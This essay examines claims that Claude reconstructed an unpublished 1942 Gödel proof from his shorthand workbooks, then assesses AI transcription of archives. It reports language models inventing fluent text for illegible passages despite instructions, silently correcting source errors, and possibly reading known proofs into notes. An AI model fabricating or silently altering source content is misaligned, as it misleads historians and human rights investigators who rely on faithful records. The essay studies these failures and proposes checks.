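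The American logician Alonzo Church introduced Cohen's work at the ceremony. Gödel discussed an earlier proof of his own in letters to Church in 1966 and to the German logician Wolfgang Rautenberg in 1967. Urquhart (2003) read the newly published letters and described the claim in *Goedel Volumes 4 and 5*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Gödel had supposedly found the proof in 1942, working in simple type theory, not ZF, and he said he had some notes on it.

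This is less than the reports of November 2026 suggest. EconoTimes, Kowal, Life.ru and InternetUA all wrote that Gödel had claimed either the independence of the axiom of choice or something similar to Cohen's result, without mentioning type theory.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, posted two paragraphs of the Guardian article. According to these, Gödel made the claim in reaction to Cohen's medal, but could not reconstruct a proof from his notes when other logicians pressed him for one. The discussion with Church may have started a little earlier. One of Gödel's letters to him bears the date 10 August 1966, six days before the congress opened, when Church was presumably preparing his speech.

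Gödel also likened his method to Scott and Solovay's version of forcing, which allows truth values between true and false. If the comparison is fair, his 1942 method was more ambitious than Fraenkel's swapping of atoms.

In print, Gödel credited Cohen, at least for the continuum hypothesis. In a postscript to his essay on the subject, he wrote that the question of whether the axioms decide the hypothesis was "settled in the negative by Paul J. Cohen".

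Urquhart called the alleged independence proof a mystery. He asked whether Gödel's papers really contained nothing about it apart from the letters, because it seemed unlike Gödel to mention notes that did not exist. If von Plato has identified the right pages, the notes do exist, which would be worth knowing even if the argument in them were hopeless.

### Which theorem would it have been?

The value of a proof in type theory depends on what the individuals are. If they can be any objects, Fraenkel's method is enough, and Polish logicians had proved a version of the result before the early 1950s. If the individuals are the whole numbers, nobody is known to have had a proof before the 1960s.

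Gödel usually worked with the whole numbers. They are the lowest level of the type theory in his 1931 incompleteness paper, as *Russell and Gödel* points out, and he used them again in a 1936 result about the lengths of proofs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If he did the same in 1942, he was working on the harder problem.

| Theorem | Within reach of Fraenkel's method? | Compared with Cohen's result |
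|---|---|---|
| Type theory with arbitrary individuals can't prove choice | Yes | Much weaker |
| Type theory with whole numbers as individuals can't prove choice | No | Weaker, but with the same main difficulty |
| ZF can't prove choice | No | The same |

A proof of the second theorem would have been a remarkable achievement in 1942, twenty-one years before Cohen.

He would still have had more work to do to extend the proof from type theory to ZF. Any statement of type theory mentions only finitely many levels, so one can define truth values for level 1, then level 2, and so on up to the highest level mentioned. For ZF, one has to continue through all the ordinals and also check the replacement axiom, by which applying a rule to every member of a set produces another set. Type theory has no counterpart to this axiom. Set theorists today know how to do both, but in 1942 nobody had done it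 for a model of this kind.

### Could Gödel have had something like forcing in 1942?

In December 1937 Gödel told the mathematician Karl Menger that he was working on the independence of the continuum hypothesis and didn't yet know whether he would succeed. Callard and Yourgrau quote this from an article by Cohen, who added that Gödel seems to have devoted himself to trying to prove independence from 1941 to 1946.

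Other logicians were already asking about the axiom of choice. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was in the audience when Gödel lectured on the continuum hypothesis at Brown University on 15 November 1940. Van Atten and Kennedy quote a note of remarks that Carnap had planned to make but didn't, in which he contrasted the undecidable statements of Gödel's 1931 paper with statements such as the axiom of choice.

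Gödel's work on intuitionism in these years could also have led him towards forcing. Brouwer accepted infinite sequences that a person makes up one term at a time, without following any rule. At any moment only finitely many terms exist, so anything one can say about such a sequence must rest on a finite part of it. Statements about Cohen's new sets rest on his conditions in the same way.

The two subjects also treat "not" in almost the same way. In forcing, a condition forces "not A" if no extension of the condition forces A. An intuitionist can assert "not A" about an unfinished sequence if no continuation of the sequence would establish A.

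For example, suppose someone is making up a sequence of heads and tails, and the first three terms are all tails. Let A be the statement "heads comes up at some point":

1. One can't assert A yet, because heads has not come up.
2. One can't assert "not A" either, because the next term could be heads.
3. However the sequence continues, heads will remain possible until it comes up. So nobody will ever be in a position to assert "not A", and one can already assert "not not A".

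In ordinary logic, "not not A" means the same as A, so here heads must come up at some point. This is also true of Cohen's generic sets. Every condition can be extended to one in which heads comes up, so heads must come up in a generic sequence.

A logician who knew both intuitionism and set theory as well as Gödel did could therefore have arrived at something like forcing. The University of Helsinki's 2019 description of the project linked Brouwer's method to Gödel's ideas on the continuum hypothesis, though not explicitly to his proof about the axiom of choice.

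This closeness between the two subjects also makes the notes harder to interpret. A passage Gödel wrote about Brouwer's sequences could look like an early form of forcing to a reader who knows Cohen's method, whether or not Gödel had independence in mind.

### How serious was the wrong definition?

Von Plato's first task for Claude was to find out whether the workbooks contain the independence proof, according to the paragraphs that theHigherGeometer posted. The answer was that they almost do. "He was just one step away," von Plato told The Guardian. He said that Gödel got one definition wrong but had used the right one two years earlier, and would probably have returned to it if he had continued for a few more months.

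None of the reports identifies the definition, so "one step" is hard to judge. A wrong definition can be a slip or a sign that the main idea is missing. Two made-up cases show the difference.

Suppose someone had written down Fraenkel's proof but let the model contain every object with a finite support, forgetting to require that the object's members also have finite supports. The model would then contain the set of all choice functions but none of its members, so that set would be a second empty set, which the axioms forbid. A careful reader would soon find the few extra words needed to repair the definition.

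A single wrong definition can also mean that a key idea is missing. Suppose someone had written down Cohen's proof but added arbitrary new sets to the model instead of generic ones. Everything else could look exactly like the finished proof, but the enlarged collection might no longer satisfy ZF. Fixing this requires the concept of a generic set, which is central to Cohen's discovery, so the author could have been years away from a proof.

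If Gödel had already written down the right definition, his mistake was probably closer to a slip, though that depends on what he had written it for. If he was right to date the proof to 1942, the earlier definition comes from about 1940, when he was still publishing and lecturing on the other half of the problem. It would then be in one of the first six workbooks, or in another series of notebooks.

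If Gödel introduced the definition in 1940 for an independence proof and misremembered it two years later, von Plato's description is fair. But Gödel could have introduced it for something else, such as the constructible universe. Claude would then have discovered that a definition from one project repairs an argument from another, and there may be no sign that Gödel ever saw the connection.

There is also reason to doubt that a few more months would have been enough, because Gödel may have had much longer. If Cohen was right that Gödel kept attempting independence proofs until 1946, he had about four years after 1942 to notice the mistake. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates his turn to philosophy to about 1943, so he may have dropped the subject sooner than Cohen thought.

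The other reason is that Gödel went back to the problem in the 1960s and still couldn't produce the proof. He had his own notes, which contained the right definition, and by then he also knew Cohen's proof. Von Plato's account explains why he got stuck, since the argument breaks down at the wrong definition. But it also means that Gödel either failed to find the right one in his notes or did not recognize that he needed it. He was about sixty, and may not have tried for long.

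Von Plato also admires the structure of the argument, which he says makes "all of these results of set theory follow a uniform pattern". Forcing is similar, since one can prove different independence results by keeping the general method and changing the conditions. If Gödel had a method that general in 1942, it would matter more than any one theorem he proved with it. But von Plato does not name the other results in the quoted paragraphs, so it is unclear whether Gödel worked them out or whether von Plato and Claude saw that they would follow.

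### Whose proof did Claude reconstruct?

The reconstruction passed the check in Coq, but this is weaker evidence about Gödel than it sounds. The theorem was already known to be true, because Cohen's result covers type theory as well as ZF. Claude learned his proof and many later versions in training, so it could have produced a valid proof from very poor notes, or from none at all. If nobody had known how to prove the theorem, a valid proof built from the workbooks would be much stronger evidence that they contained the main ideas.

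The reports also don't state the theorem that Coq checked. It could be any of the three in the table, or a narrower statement about one model. If it was about ZF, Claude went beyond what Gödel claimed in the 1960s, and someone other than Gödel supplied the extension. If it was about type theory with arbitrary individuals, the result is correct but would have been unremarkable even in 1942.

There is therefore still no answer to Hamkins's question of how much of the reconstruction is Gödel's and how much is Claude's. According to Life.ru, he also objected that a resemblance to Cohen's later proof does not mean Gödel had completed his own. Kowal similarly wrote that the Coq result doesn't automatically entitle Gödel to credit for Cohen's achievement and that the matter needs independent mathematical and historical study.

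A language model might fill gaps in the notes with later logic, and that risk is especially great here because Cohen's proof is so well known. Claude could have picked out the "right" definition in an earlier notebook because it resembles one in modern textbooks.

Von Plato's question to Claude may have made this worse. If a language model can already reproduce a particular proof, and someone asks it whether a thousand pages of notes contain that proof, it is likely to find something similar. Claude would probably answer "Yes, almost" if Gödel nearly had the proof, but also if he had a few of the ingredients and Claude could combine them.

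People have the same difficulty. Kanamori (2007) observed in *Gödel and Set Theory* that it is hard today to see how far Gödel had to go, conceptually and technically, in his published work on sets. It must be at least as hard to see how far he still had to go in his unpublished work. TheHigherGeometer concluded from the Guardian article that Gödel had all the ingredients in the 1940s and just hadn't put them together, but knowing which ingredients a proof needs is a large part of finding it.

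Some of these objections have good answers. Von Plato's project was already referring to a 1942 proof by 2019, so Claude did not invent the idea that there was something in the notes. The claim has since become more modest, as the University of Helsinki wrote of a "proof", whereas von Plato now says Gödel was one step short of one. If Claude were merely reading Cohen's proof into the notes, it could easily have corrected the definition without saying so and reported a complete proof. Von Plato can point to a specific mistake, which suggests that someone compared the argument with what Gödel wrote.

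If von Plato is right, the repair also came from Gödel's own notes, which would be much better evidence than a repair from a modern textbook. A list of features of the argument that Cohen and Scott never used would also help von Plato's case more than the similarities do, because Claude could not have taken those features from their work.

Even so, anyone in his position would be inclined to accept a reconstruction that worked. He had spent years with these notebooks, and his project had publicly described the argument as a proof long before Claude confirmed most of it.

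### Does unpublished work earn credit?

Hamkins also objected that people don't get credit for work they share with nobody, according to Archipel des Sciences. On this view, Cohen would deserve the credit even if Gödel had written out a perfect proof.

Logicians have usually treated such cases this way, and several of the cases involve Gödel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had probably found by 1931 that arithmetic cannot define its own concept of truth, but he didn't publish the result. Logicians credit it to Alfred Tarski. Urquhart noticed another example in a letter of January 1931, in which John von Neumann told Gödel that he had a method for deciding a class of statements about provability. Von Neumann seems to have solved a problem for which George Boolos published the first solution in 1976.

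In 1936 Gödel published a short abstract stating that some theorems have far shorter proofs in a stronger system than in a weaker one. He never submitted a proof, and Sam Buss published the first full proof of Gödel's original version only in 1994. The result is still known as Gödel's theorem because he announced it. Had he published a similar abstract about the axiom of choice in 1942, logicians would probably have associated the problem with his name, even though his proof had a mistake.

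Gödel once had to judge how much credit someone deserves for coming within a step of a theorem. In his 1929 doctoral thesis, he proved that the standard rules of elementary logic are complete, meaning that they are enough to prove every logically valid statement. In 1923, the Norwegian mathematician Thoralf Skolem had already published nearly everything the proof needs. Gödel conceded in a 1967 letter, written the same year as his letter to Rautenberg, that his theorem was "an almost trivial consequence" of Skolem's work. But he pointed out that nobody, including Skolem, had drawn the conclusion at the time, and he blamed this on the philosophical prejudices of the period.

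By that standard, Gödel had not proved the independence of the axiom of choice in 1942 if he never combined the right definition with the rest of the argument. His position was weaker than Skolem's in one respect, because Skolem had published the ingredients for others to use.

Callard and Yourgrau wrote before the news about the workbooks, and only about the continuum hypothesis. They object to the usual statement that Cohen proved the hypothesis independent, because Gödel proved one half of the result and Cohen the other. Someone could defend the usual statement by saying that Cohen finished the job, but they argue that the order in which the halves appeared can't determine who proved what. Suppose Gödel had put his half in a drawer in 1939 and published it in 1965, after Cohen's. If the person who finishes gets credit for the whole, Gödel would then have proved independence on his own,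 although neither proof would be any different, which they consider absurd.

Gödel may have had a real unpublished result on the axiom of choice. If his 1942 argument had been complete and had covered ZF, he would have proved both halves of the independence result himself, regardless of who deserves credit. Hamkins's point about sharing would still be a reason to honour Cohen, since other mathematicians learned the method from him. But the question hardly arises, because von Plato agrees that Gödel's argument was incomplete.

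Gödel could also have sincerely believed that he had a proof in 1942 and been wrong, since mathematicians sometimes miss mistakes in their own arguments. The lack of a valid proof therefore wouldn't show that he was lying in 1966, although the Guardian paragraphs describe the search as a way to find out whether he had been telling the truth.

### Could Gödel have won a Fields Medal for it?

Archipel des Sciences reports that von Plato thinks Gödel would probably have won the 1940 Fields Medal if he had published this work in time. Xataka Ciencia similarly wrote in its headline that the notes could have earned him the highest honour in mathematics.

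Nobody received a Fields Medal in 1940. The first two went to other mathematicians in 1936, and there were no more until 1950 because the Second World War interrupted the congresses where they are awarded. By Gödel's own account, the proof also dates from 1942, so he could not have published it in time for a 1940 congress.

If the Fields Medal had been awarded in 1940, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and consistency proofs would have made him a strong candidate even without the workbooks. By 1950 he was 44, and the committees have reserved the medal for mathematicians of about forty or younger.

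Perhaps von Plato meant only that the work was good enough for a Fields Medal, and outlets added the year when they retold the remark. Cohen's medal shows that a result of this kind could win one. But his was not for the axiom of choice alone, and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Paul Joseph Cohen* gives the continuum hypothesis as the reason for the award, without mentioning choice. Cohen had also provided a method that other mathematicians could use straight away. A proof about choice in type theory would have been a smaller achievement, unless Gödel's method was as general as von Plato believes.

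### What would settle the question?

Von Plato could help most by publishing the notebook pages that contain the argument, along with the earlier page that has the right definition. This may be only a few pages. Other readers of Gabelsberger shorthand could then check what Gödel wrote and whether the earlier definition had anything to do with independence.

Each page also has to be dated, because a correction in the margin could be from 1942 or from the 1960s, when Gödel was trying to reconstruct the proof. Von Plato has dealt with such questions before. He mentions in his preface that, while editing the incompleteness notebooks, he discovered that Gödel had changed a manuscript after submitting it for publication.

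A word-for-word German transcription should appear next to the pages. In the same preface, von Plato explains that he sometimes translated straight from the shorthand into English. That works well for an edition, but a translator who already knows how an argument should go may choose words that fit it. The transcription should keep Gödel's crossings-out and gaps, because Claude is most likely to have added something there.

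One could then go through the reconstruction and mark each step in one of three ways:

- Gödel wrote it down.
- It follows easily from what he wrote.
- Claude or von Plato supplied it.

This would answer much of Hamkins's question about authorship. Logicians would disagree about some steps in the middle group, but the proof would be mostly Gödel's if the third group contained only routine calculations, and mostly Claude's if it contained the construction of the indistinguishable sets.

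The Coq files would show which system the final theorem is about. A set theorist could then tell fairly quickly which row of the table it belongs to. The files would also show where the reconstruction uses the repaired definition, and so how much of the argument depends on it.

It is harder to test whether the repair came from the notes, because Claude can't forget Cohen's proof. But researchers could give Claude the transcriptions again, in a fresh session, without the page that contains the right definition. If Claude still repaired the argument in the same way, it would not have needed Gödel's earlier definition, and the repair could have come from its training. If it failed or proposed a different repair, the missing page must have made a difference. Researchers would need to run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same request.

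The question should also be reworded to ask what the passage proves and where it goes wrong, without naming the axiom of choice.

Researchers could also test how often Claude finds a near-proof where none exists. For example, they could ask it whether the workbooks contain a proof that analysis is consistent, which Gödel tried and failed to find. If Claude again answered "yes, almost" and repaired the argument with ideas that other logicians published decades later, its answer about the axiom of choice would be much less credible.

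## Could the same method work on Gödel's other notebooks and other archives?

Von Plato plans to turn to Gödel's notebooks on physics and cosmology once he finishes his current projects in logic, according to EconoTimes, which gave no date. His latest European grant is for logic and dates from 2025, so this could be several years away.

### The notebooks on physics and cosmology

Gödel's best-known work in physics, published in 1949, is a solution of Einstein's equations for gravity, which relate the shape of space and time to the matter in the universe. In Gödel's solution all matter rotates, and a traveller who went far enough out and around could return to their own past. Our universe can't be exactly like this, because it is expanding and Gödel's isn't. But he was interested in whether the real universe rotates, and Dawson's biography mentions notebooks in which he tabulated the orientations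 of galaxies.

None of the November reports mentions a transcription of the physics notebooks. Von Plato plans to use the new grant for the workbooks and for notes by Gentzen and Bernays, so he may not have started on the physics notebooks. If he hasn't, someone will have to transcribe the shorthand before Claude can work on them as it did on the workbooks.

Some of Gödel's thinking about physics is in his philosophical notebooks, whose editing is further along. The Kurt Gödel Research Centre is preparing the first complete edition of the 15 surviving volumes, according to the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences page *The critical edition of the notebooks 'Maxims / Philosophy'*. That edition could also help with the physics notebooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the boundary between his mathematical and philosophical work as artificial in nearly all cases.

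### Can a machine read shorthand?

Researchers usually measure a transcription by its character error rate. This is the number of characters one has to replace, insert or delete to get the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. If a program reads *Punkt* as *Pult*, one has to replace the *l* with an *n* and insert a *k*. That is two changes for a five-letter word, so the error rate is 40%. The word error rate counts whole words instead of characters.

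The first project to apply modern handwriting recognition to shorthand used the notes of Astrid Lindgren, the Swedish author of *Pippi Longstocking*. She drafted and edited all her fiction in Melin, a Swedish system based partly on Gabelsberger, and described her notes as impossible to interpret, but volunteers trained as stenographers could read them. In *Handwritten Stenography Recognition and the LION Dataset*, Heil and Nauwerck (2023) used the volunteers' transcriptions of 198 pages to train a program.

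They cut the pages into 2,900 lines and set aside those with crossings-out or additions, about a fifth of the total. The program learned from several chapters of *The Brothers Lionheart*, and Heil and Nauwerck then tested it on another chapter and on excerpts from Lindgren's other works:

| Test material | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another chapter of the same novel | 27% | 52% |
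| Other works by Lindgren | 39% | 65% |

A program of the same kind has a character error rate of only about 4% on a medieval manuscript collection of similar size. Shorthand is harder because a single sign can stand for a whole word. In Melin shorthand, the sign for *o* also means *och* ("and"), so misreading one stroke can produce several wrong letters. The size and slant of a sign also affect its meaning, and Lindgren was sloppy about both.

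Heil and Nauwerck improved the results by telling the program which common words and letter groups have their own signs, and by making about 9,400 artificial lines from Lindgren's words, cut out and pasted together in random order. The best versions still got about a quarter of the characters and 45% of the words wrong.

Programs for Gabelsberger do better, mainly because they were trained on more data. Matić-Chalkitis's *Faulhaber* (2024), a model for the handwriting of the Munich cardinal Michael von Faulhaber, was trained on 829 pages of his papers and has a character error rate of 12%. Matić-Chalkitis's *Gabelsberger_natural* (2024) was trained on 1,281 pages by several writers and has a rate of 13%. Transkribus, which hosts both models, describes a rate below 10% as good for most handwriting.

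These rates come from pages similar to the training material, and a new writer's hand can be much harder to read. Rabus (2024), in *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen ‚smarter‘ HTR für unterschiedliche Sprachen und Schriftsysteme*, listed a Gabelsberger model for Faulhaber as a success and a generic one as a failure. Rabus, who led the Freiburg project behind both of Matić-Chalkitis's models, called shorthand the *Endgegner* (the final boss in a video game) of handwriting recognition. But he also showed that a program can sometimes read what an expert can't. In one text in another German shorthand, the human transcriber could read only *Hoch*, while the program produced *Hochablass*, the name of a weir in Augsburg.

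Von Plato already has the material he would need to train a program on Gödel's handwriting. If his transcription of the workbooks is complete, it covers 1,009 pages, more than the Faulhaber model was trained on, and he could add the 368 pages of *Resultate Grundlagen*. Someone would have to match the German text to the notebooks line by line, which would take time but much less expertise than reading the shorthand.

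The program would probably do worse on the physics notebooks than on the workbooks, because the vocabulary is different. The character error rate rose from 27% to 39% between one of Lindgren's books and another, even though both were in the same script. Gödel's faded pencil and frequent crossings-out would make transcription harder still, but correcting a rough transcription could be faster than starting from scratch.

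Researchers at the University of Erlangen have funding for two projects that will train AI models on shorthand and papyrus collections, according to the university's *Schmidt Science Foundation awards two Computational Humanities Projects*. They hope to build general tools for sources that are hard to read.

### How well do language models read old handwriting?

Large language models such as Claude and Gemini have also become good at reading old handwriting from images, and they need no special training on a particular writer. *Gemini as Transcriber*, an article on editing historical documents, describes a test on English cursive from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gemini got 11% of the words wrong and Claude 16%, though many of these mistakes were minor. Transkribus got about 20% wrong, but less than 10% after training on the collection in question. Generative History's *Gemini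 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* declares the problem solved, based on a test of a newer Gemini model on 50 English documents from the same centuries.

In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed printed German patents from 1877 to 1918, and its text was more accurate than the research assistants' in 27 of 41 files. The model also added some text that wasn't in the scans and left out part of one patent.

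None of these tests included Gabelsberger shorthand, so they don't show whether Claude could have read the workbooks directly. Von Plato could find out in an afternoon by giving Claude images of a few pages he has already transcribed. His transcriptions would suit this test because they are unpublished, so Claude can't have memorized them in training.

A low median error rate can hide serious mistakes. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 programs on poor microfilm scans of 175 typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best language model had a median character error rate of 1.7% but a mean of 11.2%, because it read most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few.

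The researchers found that older programs' mistakes tended to be garbled words, which a reader notices, while language models wrote fluent Spanish that wasn't on the page. The language models corrected spelling mistakes, added people to lists of names and replaced one country with another, often where the original was perfectly legible. The researchers had told the models to mark unreadable text as illegible, but most filled a completely unreadable area with plausible words. In a much smaller test by MF Norwegian School of Theology on a Latin manuscript, Claude was the only model that sometimes left a gap for words it couldn't read.

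Names are especially hard to transcribe because the rest of the sentence gives few clues to them. In another test described in *Gemini as Transcriber*, two historians had a version of GPT-4o transcribe a visitors' register from the 1930s, and it misread 12% of the dates, 27% of the names and 36% of the places.

Using a second model to correct the first one's transcription has had mixed results. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their program read 82% of the words in medieval legal manuscripts correctly, and 88% after Gemini corrected its output. But Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, found that correction made transcriptions of eighteenth-century Russian books worse. In Rabus's experiments, correction was sometimes catastrophic, and it helped only with modern languages for which there is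 plenty of text. German is one of these, but Gödel's abbreviated notes are far from ordinary German.

### Why a plausible guess is dangerous in mathematics

Most small mistakes in ordinary prose are harmless because the rest of the sentence shows what the writer meant. Formulas have much less of this redundancy. For example, "*x* < *y*" and "*x* ≤ *y*" both make sense, and the surrounding text may not show which one Gödel wrote.

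His rotating universe is a good example. Take a circle of radius *r* around the axis of rotation, in suitable units. Whether a traveller could follow the circle and arrive back at the moment of departure depends on this quantity:

sinh⁴ *r* − sinh² *r*

Here sinh is a standard function that starts at 0 and grows with *r*. The journey is possible when the quantity is positive, which happens when sinh *r* is greater than 1, meaning *r* is greater than about 0.88. If a program misread the exponent 4 as a 2, the quantity would be zero for every circle, and no traveller could make the journey into the past.

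Even a program with a low error rate is likely to make a mistake in a long formula. If it gets 2% of characters wrong and the mistakes are independent, its chance of copying a 60-character formula correctly is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. At the Faulhaber model's 12% error rate, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. Gödel's formulas use ordinary symbols, so a program may well read them more accurately than the shorthand, but it would have to be very accurate to copy long formulas correctly.

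In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested 13 programs on handwritten text and mathematics, including solutions from more than 6,000 students' answer sheets. The program with the best overall score had a character error rate of 25% on easy multi-line passages and 57% on hard ones, which averaged 13 lines. The best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose material that earlier models had found difficult, and the only closed model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024.

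The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the rates. Some models corrected the students' errors, inserted plausible intermediate steps or left out symbols that were hard to read. Any of these could seriously mislead a historian of mathematics. According to von Plato, Gödel's argument about the axiom of choice contains a wrong definition. If a model had corrected it while transcribing, without marking the change, Claude would have received a complete proof, and von Plato might have concluded that Gödel had one twenty years before Cohen.

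Coq would not have caught this. In fact, it would have accepted the corrected version more readily than the original.

Old notation creates a similar problem. Levchenko found that language models inserted archaic letters from the wrong historical period into the Russian texts. A model could also confuse periods in logic. The symbol ⊃ commonly meant "if … then" in Gödel's day but now usually means that one set contains another.

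A practical safeguard is to have two very different programs transcribe each page and have a person check every place where the transcriptions differ. Gardella and colleagues noticed that different models invented different words for the same unreadable area, so a comparison would often reveal invented words. It would miss a correction that both programs made, such as changing a false formula into a well-known true one.

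### Do models reliably find overlooked results?

Accurate transcriptions don't guarantee that a model can tell whether a result in them is new. An episode from October 2025 shows how easily people can misunderstand what a model has found.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists on a website. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that had been open for decades. Bloom called this a misrepresentation, and Weil deleted his post. "Open" on Bloom's website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

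The searches were still useful. Some of the solutions were in papers that didn't mention Erdős or used different terms, and a specialist could easily have missed them.

Google DeepMind carried out a more systematic search and published the results in January 2026. Its researchers ran a system based on the Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. They then examined 200 of the proposed solutions:

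- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were technically correct, but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended.
- 13 were correct and answered the real problem.

Solutions to 8 of these 13 problems were already in the literature. The other 5 solutions seemed to be new. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the share of wrong answers would be lower today. But being better at mathematics doesn't automatically make a model better at identifying whether a problem has already been solved.

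Claude could search the literature for each of the 663 statements in Gödel's notebooks, and a person could easily confirm any earlier or later paper it found. If it found nothing, the result could still be known. Until specialists have looked at them, the topics von Plato reported as "unexplored" may, like Bloom's "open" problems, already be in the literature.

The Erdős searches also don't show how many published solutions the models missed, because nobody has a complete list. Von Plato could measure how many results Claude misses in the notebooks, because scholars already know of many results in *Resultate Grundlagen* that Gödel first sketched in the workbooks. He could give Claude the workbooks without the book, ask for a list of results again, and count how many of the known sketches appear on it.

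### How Aeneas restores Latin inscriptions

Historians have already tested AI under more controlled conditions on damaged Roman inscriptions. Google DeepMind and several universities trained a model called Aeneas on about 176,000 Latin inscriptions and described it in *Nature* in July 2025. Given a damaged text, Aeneas suggests words for the gaps, estimates the date and place of origin, and finds similar inscriptions for comparison.

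To measure the model's accuracy, the researchers hid parts of inscriptions whose wording they knew. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct text was among the model's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time. This fell to 58% when the model wasn't given the length of the gap. It picked the correct Roman province from 62 options 72% of the time, and its dates were within about 13 years of the historians' estimates.

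The researchers also asked 23 historians to work with the model. The historians found the similar inscriptions it suggested useful as starting points in 90% of cases. These inscriptions may be more valuable than the restorations, because a historian can look them up and judge whether they support the restored text.

Roman inscriptions are much more repetitive than Gödel's notes. Thousands of gravestones use the same few formulas, so a model can often fill a gap from similar stones, whereas a gap in an original proof may have no parallel. The same test would still work on Gödel's notes if von Plato hid words and symbols that he can read with certainty, asked Claude to restore them and counted how often it was right. He would then know how far to trust its suggestions for the words he can't read.

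### Which archives have the same advantages?

The workbooks were an unusually good case. Von Plato could read the shorthand, had prepared transcriptions and understood the subject well enough to review Claude's explanation. Gödel's claims were also mathematical, so Coq could check whether they were true. Few archives have all of these advantages:

| Material | Transcription | People who can judge the result | Formal check of the content |
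|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's workbooks | Yes, but unpublished | A few logicians who read Gabelsberger | Possible for most statements |
| His physics notebooks | None known | The same few readers, with help from physicists | Possible for the mathematics |
| His philosophical notebooks | In progress | Philosophers and historians | Rarely possible |
| Lindgren's notepads | Partial | Stenographers and literary scholars | Not possible |
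| Uruguay's military archive | A small sample | Historians and human rights investigators | Not possible |

The notes by Gentzen and Bernays that von Plato also wants to transcribe are the closest match to the workbooks. Both men were logicians, and von Plato knows their work well. Their notes would be a better next test of the method than Gödel's physics notebooks, unless von Plato already has a transcription of those notebooks.

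The physics notebooks have an important advantage because much of their mathematics can be checked without Gödel's explanations. If he wrote down a shape for the universe, a computer can put it into Einstein's equations and check whether they hold. This would catch the misread exponent in the example above, since the altered formula no longer solves the equations. It would not catch errors in the tables of galaxies, where a misread number looks as reasonable as the right one. Someone would have to check those tables against the astronomical data Gödel used.

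In archives without a formal check, the only way to confirm a transcription is to look at the original. A mistake in transcribing Lindgren's drafts might lead a scholar to misjudge how she revised a scene. The Uruguayan archive has more than three million pages, and investigators use such records to identify victims of the dictatorship. A language model could make the archive searchable within weeks, but an investigator would still have to check each name against the scanned page before relying on it.
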